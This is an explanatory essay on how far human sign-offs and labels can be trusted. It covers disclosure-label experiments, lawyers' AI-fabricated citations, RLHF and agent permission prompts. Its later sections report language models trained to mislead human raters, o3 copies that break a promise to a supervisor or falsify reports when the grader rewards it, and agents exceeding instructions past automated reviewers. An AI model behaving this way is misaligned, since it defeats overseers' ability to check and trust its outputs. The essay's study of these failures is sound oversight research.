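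In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) varied both the label and the truth of headlines shown to 4,976 American and British participants. In their first experiment, an AI label lowered ratings of AI-written headlines by 0.17 points on a six-point scale. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines, so the label reduced trust without helping readers distinguish true headlines from false ones. A "False" label lowered ratings by 0.56 points and did help readers distinguish them, because it appeared only on false headlines.

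### The same comments under five labels

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found that one label made readers worse at telling good arguments from bad ones. They asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories, from 1 (not at all accurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One of these argued that people should stick to the tradition of fearing snakes because it had long saved lives in Nepal. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups, told four groups who had written the comments, and told the fifth nothing about authorship.

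| Stated author | Sound comments | Fallacious comments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 3.87 | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| AI | 3.81 | 2.53 | 1.28 |
| AI with human assistance | 3.88 | 2.59 | 1.29 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.86 | 3.37 | 0.49 |
| Human | 3.77 | 3.35 | 0.42 |

Sound comments scored about the same under every label, but fallacious ones scored almost a point higher when readers thought a human had written them, alone or with an AI's help. Under these human labels, readers lost about two-thirds of their ability to separate good arguments from bad. The effect of the label depended on the quality of the argument, which statisticians call an interaction. If readers simply thought that people argue better than machines, they should have rated the sound comments higher under the human labels too, and the scale left more than a point of room to do so.

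The AI label didn't make readers more critical than no label did. This is puzzling if people assume that unlabelled text is human, as Altay and Gilardi's results suggest, because readers should then have judged the unlabelled comments like those labelled human. Perhaps telling people that a human wrote something reassures them in a way that their own assumption doesn't.

Participants in the two groups with a human as the main author also finished sooner, averaging 25 minutes 5 seconds versus 28 minutes 17 seconds for the others, or about six seconds less per comment. Nahar and colleagues take this as a sign that these readers used the label as a peripheral cue, relying on it instead of thinking the argument through. The times fit that explanation but don't prove it, since someone who sees nothing wrong with a comment has no reason to spend longer on it.

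Readers had little sense that anything was wrong. Those who saw the human label were about as confident in their ratings of fallacious comments (3.79 out of 5) as those who saw the AI label (3.87). When the researchers asked everyone to rank the five kinds of disclosure, 348 people put "human" first and 461 put "no disclosure" last. Yet readers who saw no label had told good arguments from bad at least as well as any other group.

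The effect that Nahar and colleagues found is several times larger than those found by Altay and Gilardi and by Wang and colleagues, so it needs replicating. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, attributed to an expert AI, a human policy expert or nobody. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and attributing them to AI did not make them less persuasive. Nahar and colleagues' participants also knew that they were looking for bad reasoning, and half the comments contained it, so they may have been more alert than ordinary readers. Spotting a fallacy also differs from spotting a wrong answer, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

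The researchers gave the same comments and labels to three language models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The labels made no significant difference to the models' ratings of fallacious comments. Gemini separated sound from fallacious comments best, with rating gaps of 1.17 to 1.34. People who saw no label did slightly better, and people who saw the human label did worse than any of the models. The fallacies that the models rated highest (appeals to nature and tradition) also differed from those that people rated highest (hasty generalisations and false dilemmas). An overseer might therefore use a model to recheck approved outputs, since the name on them would influence it less and it might catch errors that the reviewer tends to miss.

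### Who wrote it and who helped

The two mixed labels contain nearly the same words, but only "human with AI assistance" led readers to miss errors. When asked how the comments were written, people who saw that label tended to describe human ideas that an AI had polished, while people who saw "AI with human assistance" described an AI's ideas that a human had guided or corrected. This pattern comes from an exploratory analysis by a single coder, and only 67% of the "AI with human assistance" group later identified their label correctly. But excluding everyone who misremembered their label hardly changed the ratings (3.35 and 2.59 for fallacious comments).

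Altay and Gilardi's second experiment also suggests that readers care whose ideas they are reading. An unexplained AI label lowered ratings about as much as a label defined to mean that the AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. The label had no significant effect when it was defined to mean that a journalist had written the article and an AI had tidied it up, or that a journalist had chosen the topic and supplied the sources for an AI's first draft. The differences were only about a tenth of a point, but they imply that people take an unexplained "AI-generated" label to mean that no human was involved.

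Of the two mixed labels, "AI with human assistance" is closer to a sign-off. One participant wrote that the AI's comments "were later evaluated by human", which fairly describes what the clinic's doctor does. It is encouraging that readers stayed critical under this label. This also fits the chatbot study, in which a doctor's revisions did not make the AI's replies seem more reliable.

However, Nahar and colleagues tested labels of authorship, not approval. They didn't tell readers that a person had checked the logic of the comments or could have rejected them, or that the supposed human author had any expertise. A doctor's approval is a claim about quality, and readers may read less critically when they see one than when they see only a human author label.

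A sign-off can also look like authorship. If nobody mentions the AI, the clinic's patient sees her doctor's name at the bottom of the reply and assumes he wrote it. A line saying that an AI drafted the reply and a doctor approved it would put her closer to the readers who stayed critical. The clinic might have little incentive to add one, and the EU's AI Act exempts human-reviewed content from disclosure. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) notes that readers still want to know where such content came from.

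An accurate label can still make errors harder to spot. Humans wrote all the comments in Nahar and colleagues' experiment with AI assistance, so one of the two labels that had this effect was true.

### An AI label that made false posts more believable

In a study in China, labelling posts as AI-generated made their errors harder to spot. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, asked 433 people to rate the credibility of eight posts that GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. The posts covered food safety and disease prevention, and half of them were false. Each post was randomly shown with or without a red notice saying that it "was detected as being generated by AI".

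The notice lowered the credibility of correct posts by 0.21 points on a five-point scale. Lin and Zhang's coefficients imply that it raised the credibility of false posts by 0.71, more than three times as much. Without the notice, readers rated correct posts about 0.84 points higher than false ones. With it, they no longer told the two apart, rating false posts 0.09 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

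Attitudes to AI explain part of this. On the food posts, the notice raised the credibility of false claims by 1.42 points among people with relatively favourable views of AI and by 0.69 among people with relatively negative views. On the disease posts, attitudes made no significant difference to the notice's effect on false claims. On both topics, the notice lowered the credibility of correct posts more among people with more negative views. Lin and Zhang suggest that an AI label makes factual claims seem objective but explanations seem cold. They also suggest that Chinese readers are more inclined than Western readers to see AI as objective, but they did not test this in another country.

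The direction of the effect on false posts is surprising enough to treat with caution. It is based on four posts, which the researchers chose partly because people in a pretest found them unconvincing. The posts' ratings therefore had more room to rise than to fall. Altay and Gilardi tested more headlines on many more readers and found that an AI label lowered belief in false headlines.

An AI label misled Lin and Zhang's readers, and a human label misled Nahar and colleagues' readers. People may check less when a label names an author they already trust for that kind of content, which could explain both results. That tendency doesn't explain why the Chinese readers marked down correct posts, but it is a reason for a clinic to test the wording of its labels on its own patients.

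### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied both whether readers see a "reviewed by a human" label and whether the content is accurate. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested one-line and long disclosures on news readers, including one that a journalist had "reviewed, edited, and approved" everything. But only the long disclosures mentioned human review, so its effect can't be separated from that of the extra detail.

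The study closest to this question is a small experiment by Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. They showed 100 people answers to medical questions and attributed them to a doctor, an AI or a "Doctor assisted by A.I.". Doctors had written some of the answers and GPT-3 the rest. Four physicians had sorted the GPT-3 answers into more and less accurate. People trusted the accurate AI answers more under the doctor label than under either other label. The doctor label made no significant difference to trust in the inaccurate ones (p = 0.49).

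Taken at face value, this reverses Nahar and colleagues' result, because the human label helped accurate answers but not inaccurate ones. But the evidence is weak. With about 33 people per label and three or four answers of each kind per person, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on the inaccurate answers. Participants in a companion experiment, who saw no labels, could barely tell the two kinds of AI answer apart, rating their trustworthiness at 4.26 and 4.06 out of 5. The mixed label named the doctor first but didn't raise trust in the accurate answers, so putting the human first doesn't always increase readers' trust.

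In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), human fact checks of individual headlines helped people tell true headlines from false ones. An AI's fact checks didn't significantly help overall, even though the AI identified 90% of the false headlines. Patients who receive AI replies approved by a human have less information than these readers, because they don't see which replies were rejected.

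If a sign-off does make readers less critical, they could accept more errors than they would with no reviewer. Suppose patients would spot half of a model's wrong replies if they knew nobody had checked them, but only a tenth if a doctor's name was attached. Without review, they would act on 50 of 100 wrong replies. The clinic's lax reviewer would pass 80 of the 100, and patients would act on 72 of those. The strict reviewer would pass 20, and patients would act on 18.

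With these numbers, a reviewer has to stop at least 45 of the 100 errors before his sign-off does more good than harm. The physicians in the heart-sound study, who stopped 58%, would meet that threshold, but several other groups of reviewers would not. The calculation leaves out any benefit from patients accepting more correct replies, though Nahar and colleagues' readers did not judge sound comments more favorably when they were labeled as human-written. It also assumes that readers can spot errors. The patient who asked about ibuprofen couldn't have checked the pharmacology, so a sign-off could hardly have reduced her chance of catching a mistake, and even the lax reviewer would have made her somewhat safer.

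## Lawyers and judges who signed AI-written filings

A judge who reads a signed brief should be better protected than the clinic's patient. The lawyer who signed it is trained to check it and faces penalties for failing to, and the other side's lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes. Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure also defines what the signature means. A lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that, to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

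A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for having checked it. Courts judge the lawyer by what a reasonable lawyer would have done at the time of signing, so honestly believing that a fake case is real is no defence. The lawyer also cannot pass this duty to a colleague. Yet lawyers often sign without considering what their signature means, according to *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (Richmond, 2025).

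Judges could look up every citation, but that would repeat work the lawyers had already certified, and one purpose of Rule 11 is to streamline the courts' work. But relying on the signature has risks. In a 2025 insurance case in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, a lawyer at one firm used AI to write an outline and sent it to a second firm, which put the material in a brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the research. Michael Wilner, whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, found the cited decisions persuasive, or at least intriguing. When he tried to read them, he discovered that some didn't exist. He told the parties that he had almost included them in a judicial order, the ABA Journal reports.

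The first prominent case of this kind was *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), in which a passenger sued an airline after a serving cart hit his knee. The passenger's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, researched the filing with ChatGPT, which invented several decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca had read it for flow and grammar but did not look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers listed seven decisions that they could not find.

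### Five false citations and three lawyers

*Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), a sanctions order from a federal court in Alabama, shows how false citations can get past several lawyers. The law firm Butler Snow was defending a former head of the state's prisons against a lawsuit by Frankie Johnson, a prisoner. William Cranford drafted a motion for permission to question Johnson under oath and sent it to his supervisors, Matthew Reeves and William Lunsford. Reeves asked ChatGPT for cases showing that the questioning could go ahead despite other disputes over evidence, and added four citations without looking them up. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typos and filed the motion on 7 May 2025.

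A second motion followed that weekend. Reeves returned the draft at about 2:45 on Sunday morning with another false citation in it. Lunsford approved the next version within about fifteen minutes of receiving it, after concentrating on the facts and the bold headings. Cranford filed it on Monday.

Each motion carried the names of four lawyers. Lunsford and Daniel Chism had done no work on the first motion. Lynette Potter had done none on the second, and Cranford had included her name by mistake. None of the lawyers named on either motion had checked its citations, so a reader who took four names to mean four checks would have been wrong.

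Cranford did not usually check citations that his supervisors added. Lunsford expected whoever added a citation to verify it, and he read the second motion less closely because Reeves had already reviewed it. Reeves knew that the firm required full checks of AI research but did not do them.

Johnson's lawyers did look up the cases, and on 15 May they told the court that some appeared to be fabricated. One was cited as a 2021 ruling, but the only decision they could find under that name was from 1939 and concerned a traffic offence. Judge Anna Manasco searched for the citations herself, could not find them either, and ordered the firm's lawyers to explain.

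Manasco used the court's inherent power to punish misconduct, because Rule 11 does not cover motions about the exchange of evidence before trial. To use that power, she had to find that the lawyers' behaviour amounted to bad faith. She publicly reprimanded Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She also made them send her order to the clients, opposing lawyers and judges in all their other pending cases. She did not punish Chism, Potter or the firm, which had been warning its staff about AI since 2023.

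Butler Snow pointed out that real cases supported the same legal arguments. Manasco gave the lawyers no credit for this, calling it "a stroke of pure luck".

The firm also paid 28 lawyers at another firm to check more than 2,400 citations in 330 filings from the same group, and they found no other fabricated cases. The failure seems to have been rare, which helps explain why nobody was looking for it.

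### What the number of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-fabricated material. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in late December 2025, so it tripled in less than ten months.

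Many of these cases don't involve a lawyer's signature. Of the 50 most recent entries in a copy of the database from early May 2026, 28 concerned people representing themselves and 18 concerned lawyers. The others involved judges, a prosecutor, an arbitrator and one party the database did not identify.

With few exceptions, Charlotin includes a case only if a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on fabricated material. The database therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed and errors that lawyers fixed before filing. Nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write either, so the count can't be turned into a false-approval rate. The rise in cases could come from more use of AI, less careful checking or better detection.

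It probably also overrepresents the errors that are easiest to find. Of those 50 entries, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case, and only one was listed solely for misrepresenting a real authority. A search can show in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but someone has to read and understand a real case to find out that a brief misstates it.

### Court orders issued before anyone reviewed them

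In 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders that contained AI-assisted errors. FedScoop reports that the errors included misquotations and references to people who were not parties to the cases. After questions from Senator Charles Grassley, both judges explained what had happened in letters to the director of the courts' administrative office.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research on an opinion in a securities case, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. His staff normally put each draft through several levels of review, including a citation check, but this one reached the public docket on 30 June without that review. Defence lawyers pointed out its errors 22 days later, and he withdrew the opinion.

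Judge Henry Wingate (2025), of Mississippi, described much the same failure, which he attributed to "a lapse in human oversight". A law clerk used the AI tool Perplexity to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. The court issued the early draft on 20 July instead of a reviewed version, and replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections.

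On these accounts, the errors got through because no one reviewed the drafts. How far to trust an approval therefore depends on how often review is skipped as well as how well it works. If review stops 90% of errors but one draft in ten skips it, 19% of errors get through, nearly twice the 10% that would if every draft were reviewed. Someone reading the docket can't tell which drafts skipped review.

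Both judges removed the faulty versions from public view so that nobody would cite them. This protects other litigants but makes it harder for outsiders to examine what went wrong. Grassley asked the judges to restore the originals, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate refused, though a copy remains attached to a motion in the case.

Courts can also adopt other people's false citations or introduce their own. Charlotin's database shows that a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award in April 2026 because the award relied on sources that did not exist.

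### Why liability did not ensure checking

Penalties encourage people to check for errors only if they think there might be some. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up". Suppose a lawyer believes that skipping the check carries a one in 1,000 chance of a $2,500 fine. The expected fine is $2.50, which is worth a few seconds of the lawyer's time. Even a fine ten times larger would make little difference. The lawyer's reputation could also suffer, but that risk would also seem remote to someone who doesn't expect an error.

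Trusting AI output without checking it is a mistake even with specialised legal tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems designed to draw on real documents. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined a lawyer $2,500 for an unverified AI-drafted brief and said that ignorance of the risk was no longer an excuse.

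Knowing the risk doesn't always prevent false citations either. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) describes a New York lawyer who kept filing them despite court orders and threats of sanctions. The judge finally entered judgment against the lawyer's client, who may now have to sue the lawyer to recover the loss.

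Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), that accountability improves judgment only under certain conditions. People think most carefully when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is interested in accuracy and cares more about how they reasoned than about the outcome. People who commit to a position before learning that they must justify it tend to defend it. The lawyers in *Mata* did this when they stood by the invented cases after the court had questioned them.

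Under Rule 11, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they made a reasonable inquiry, but courts seldom ask about the inquiry until a false citation comes to light. Before then, the brief doesn't show whether the lawyer read the cases it cites. In practice, the rule comes closer to holding lawyers accountable for a bad outcome they consider unlikely than for how they checked the filing.

Accountability can still reduce automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students in a simulated flight task made fewer of these errors when they were held accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Courts could get more of this benefit by asking for evidence that the check was done. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of each cited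 case, so they will notice if a case can't be found. Florida's new rule, which UNC Law Library describes, requires filings to include a statement that the cited authorities exist and are accurately cited. This reminds lawyers what to check, but someone could still sign the statement without reading the filing.

A second signature on a filing doesn't necessarily mean that a second person checked it. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a dispute over legal fees in Mississippi, each side had an out-of-state lawyer who drafted its filings and a local lawyer who also signed them. Both drafters used AI without verifying the results, and neither local lawyer checked the citations. One of the local lawyers, Mark McClinton, had let his co-counsel add his signature to earlier filings that McClinton hadn't read. Judge Sharion Aycock called the case a prime example of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".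 She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and the drafters $2,500 and $3,500, and disqualified all four from the case.

Courts don't always punish a signer who had little chance to check. In a Delaware case reported in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but sanctioned only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute.

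Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone" helps explain when blaming the signer is unfair. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the system from scrutiny.

This idea fits the clinic's doctor, who had forty drafts to clear before lunch, better than it fits most of these lawyers. Reeves chose to use ChatGPT and had access to good legal databases. McClinton could have refused to lend his name. The idea fits Neals's intern a little better. The intern broke the rules by using ChatGPT, but the unchecked research became a public court opinion only because the judge's chambers had no safeguard to keep unreviewed drafts off the docket. Disciplining the intern would not have fixed that, and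 Neals also strengthened his review procedure.

### What made the errors possible to find

Defenders of the existing system can point out that it caught all these errors. TheNigeriaLawyer reports that in 2024 the Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on lawyers' use of AI and decided that existing rules were sufficient. Opposing lawyers exposed the false citations in *Mata* within two weeks and those in the first Alabama motion within eight days. They also found the mistakes in both judges' orders. A signature did not guarantee that the signer had checked the document, but it showed the court whom to question and Butler Snow which other filings to examine. Anonymous approvals would have made both tasks much harder.

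Sanctions can also reward the people who find errors. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his misuse of AI.

This is a good argument for naming reviewers and keeping an output's sources open to inspection, but not for treating a signature as reliable evidence that someone checked the output. The other side still has to spend time and money finding the error, and we can't tell from the cases where errors were exposed how many go unnoticed.

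*Withers* shows that an opponent may not catch false citations. The two sides' filings together contained six, which Aycock found when she tried to look up the authorities. Her court had to suspend the case and cancel the trial, and both clients lost their lawyers. The hearing did not deter Kathleen Wilson, one of the drafters. She apologised to Aycock in January 2026, then filed more AI-generated documents with fake authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court in March.

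Even so, courts have two advantages over the clinic. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up a citation, and someone on the other side usually has a reason to. The patient who asked about ibuprofen has no opponent whose job is to find mistakes in the doctor's reply, and the reply cites nothing she could look up to discover that he had overlooked her kidney results.

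## Approvals used to train AI models and to supervise AI agents

The doctor's mistaken approval of the ibuprofen reply affects only one patient unless the company that supplies the model also trains it on doctors' approvals. His mistake can then influence what the model writes to everyone else.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models, has three steps. First, people approve or reject the model's outputs, or say which of two they prefer. Second, the developer trains a separate reward model to predict these verdicts, because asking people about every output would cost too much. Third, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. Training therefore rewards predicted approval, and it makes outputs more accurate only to the extent that approval depends on accuracy.

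A model can earn more approval by being right more often or by making errors that are harder to spot. Suppose that training leaves the clinic's model right 90% of the time, and that the strict reviewer goes on approving 95% of right drafts, but that the wrong drafts become more convincing:

| Stage of training | False-approval rate | Share of drafts approved | Approved drafts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
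| Start | 20% | 87.5% | 97.7% |
| Middle | 50% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| End | 80% | 93.5% | 91.4% |

Approvals rise by six points although the model has not improved, and by the end the strict reviewer's approval is about as weak as evidence as the lax reviewer's. A developer who assumed the reviewer was as good as before would conclude that the model's accuracy had risen from 90% to 98%.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

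In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They trained one small language model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write short programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on users' comparisons of chatbots' answers on the website Chatbot Arena. For the programs, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing two easy tests, which resembled the checks people made in a pilot study.

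Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes each and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes each and could run the code. Raters earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before and after | All outputs misjudged, before and after |
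|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of outputs that were right barely changed. If it did not change at all, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong outputs. On that assumption, out of every 100 programs, raters approved about 14 more wrong ones and no more right ones. In the first row of the table, they approved about 11 more wrong answers and 5 fewer right ones, and were less accurate than if they had guessed. They spent at least as long on the outputs from after training, so they had not stopped trying.

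When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models got more answers right, and their remaining errors fooled raters far less often. The problem therefore came from the original reward, not from this kind of training itself.

The question-answering results are weaker evidence than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the experiment's code and found that the reward models never received the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it. The language model received only about 480 tokens (short pieces of text) of passages that averaged 5,000, and Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question.

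They restored the full passages, switched to a newer language model and repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part with human raters or retrain the models in the other two settings. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment were also cut short, a milder version of the same fault.

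Wen and colleagues told their critics that the limited information was a realistic part of the design. It is unrealistic for a developer with the money to do the job properly, so the size of the effect shouldn't be taken as typical. But it is fairly realistic for a rater who can't check what he approves. A doctor who never opens the kidney results will approve a reply that ignores them as readily as one that allows for them. Training on his approvals would not make the model more likely to allow for the results.

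### Behaving well for the grader

Even outputs that deserve approval can mislead an overseer if a model produces them only because it expects a reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The study's grader was automated, not human.

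Researchers took saved copies from different stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two versions of each copy on invented memos, articles and other documents. In one version's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other version's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership wanted the task finished at all costs. Each version then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was given a coding task it could complete only by breaking that promise.

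| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An overseer who tested the late copy under a grader that rewarded honesty would have seen it keep its promise 91% of the time, more often than the early copy did under either belief. That record would have been weak evidence of how the late copy behaved under a different grader.

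The same pattern appeared in a second test, on falsifying reports, and in trivial matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later copies sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices among the other three changed much less, so later copies had not simply become more responsive to whatever was in the documents. But the increase was clear in only two of the four sets of tasks that Højmark and colleagues examined most closely, and mixed in the other two.

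This evidence comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and training on the documents may have changed the model in other ways. Højmark and colleagues found a larger preference for the grader in two other models trained to cheat on coding tests, but the increase was much smaller in one of them. Nobody has shown that training on human approval has the same effect, although it also rewards a model for satisfying a judge.

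### How often people approve an agent's actions

People also approve what AI systems do. A coding agent edits files, runs commands and connects to other services for a developer, and many agents stop to ask permission before certain actions. The user who clicks "approve" is a reviewer, and an employer may rely on that click as a safeguard. A bad approval can cause immediate harm, for example by letting the agent delete a database.

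Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. They evidently do object when they have something substantial to consider, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with than a single command does.

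As with the clinic's doctors, the approval rate alone can't show whether users are checking, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. Safe requests can also cause inattention, since a user who has read fifty harmless ones has learned that reading them was a waste of time and may approve the next without looking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

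Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how often users approve requests that are known to be dangerous, how often they approve harmless ones, and whether either rate changes as prompts accumulate. Anthropic measured the first rate in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may occur because people who click quickly are more likely to reach 50 prompts.

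A false-approval rate of 86% is higher than any in the experiments on medical images, loans or grades. If real users behaved like these testers while approving about 97% of safe requests, an approval would multiply the odds that a command was safe by only about 1.1. Real users may well be more careful, because the testers were not working on their own projects and would not have been harmed by a mistake. Anthropic was also studying its own product, and the result favoured the feature it was about to make standard.

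Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured both rates and varied what the reviewer saw. In one of their scenarios, a user lets an agent send an auditor summary totals only, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains the raw invoices. A prompt that shows only the next step gives the user no way to notice. Eighty volunteers each judged six harmless and six unsafe requests, using one of four displays:

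| What the reviewer saw | Harmless requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 91.7% | 55.0% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 90.0% | 43.3% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 85.8% | 24.2% | 33 seconds |

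An approval multiplied the odds that a request was safe by about 1.7 with the short description and 3.5 with the organised evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further benefit of organising it was uncertain, and Hossain and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory. Checking the organised evidence also took longer. At the volunteers' speeds, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them, compared with 27 minutes with the short description. The volunteers also knew they were there to judge requests, half of which were unsafe, so they had more reason to be alert than someone trying to finish a project.

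### Careful with code, careless with actions

Developers often check an agent's code more carefully than the actions it takes while writing that code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, which is not a significant difference. An employer therefore can't assume that a developer who reviews code well also reads permission prompts.

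Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who inspected changes line by line reported approving several risky kinds of action less casually, but 69% of all respondents agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents produce. These habits are self-reported, so the true rates could be higher.

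Many users avoid the prompts altogether. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent start in a mode that skips them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to their files.

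### What the developers changed

Anthropic first reduced the number of permission prompts by putting the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can change project files but has no network access by default. This cut prompts by 84%, InfoQ (2026) reports. Anthropic then gave many of the remaining decisions to an automated classifier, in what it calls auto mode, and made this mode the default on several plans in August 2026.

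OpenAI made a similar change to its own coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. A second AI agent reviewed the other 720, each of which would otherwise have interrupted a user, and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

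OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests, a higher share than Anthropic's human users approve. But it rejected 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. The companies used different tests, but both results show that a reviewer can approve nearly everything and still stop most dangerous requests.

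In Anthropic's experiment, the testers added little to the classifier. They caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands it let through, so together they would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. The testers were therefore less likely to catch a dangerous command when the classifier had missed it, which is what we would expect if some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and machines.

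The automated reviewers also fail. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, Anthropic's classifier missed 17%. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer does not guarantee security and can't be relied on to expose a model hiding its intentions.

### Why keep human approvals?

Human approvals still stop some harm. The paid testers refused 143 dangerous commands, and Hossain and colleagues' volunteers rejected 45% of unsafe requests even with the least informative display. A careful reviewer could do much better than either group. Anthropic concedes that its classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

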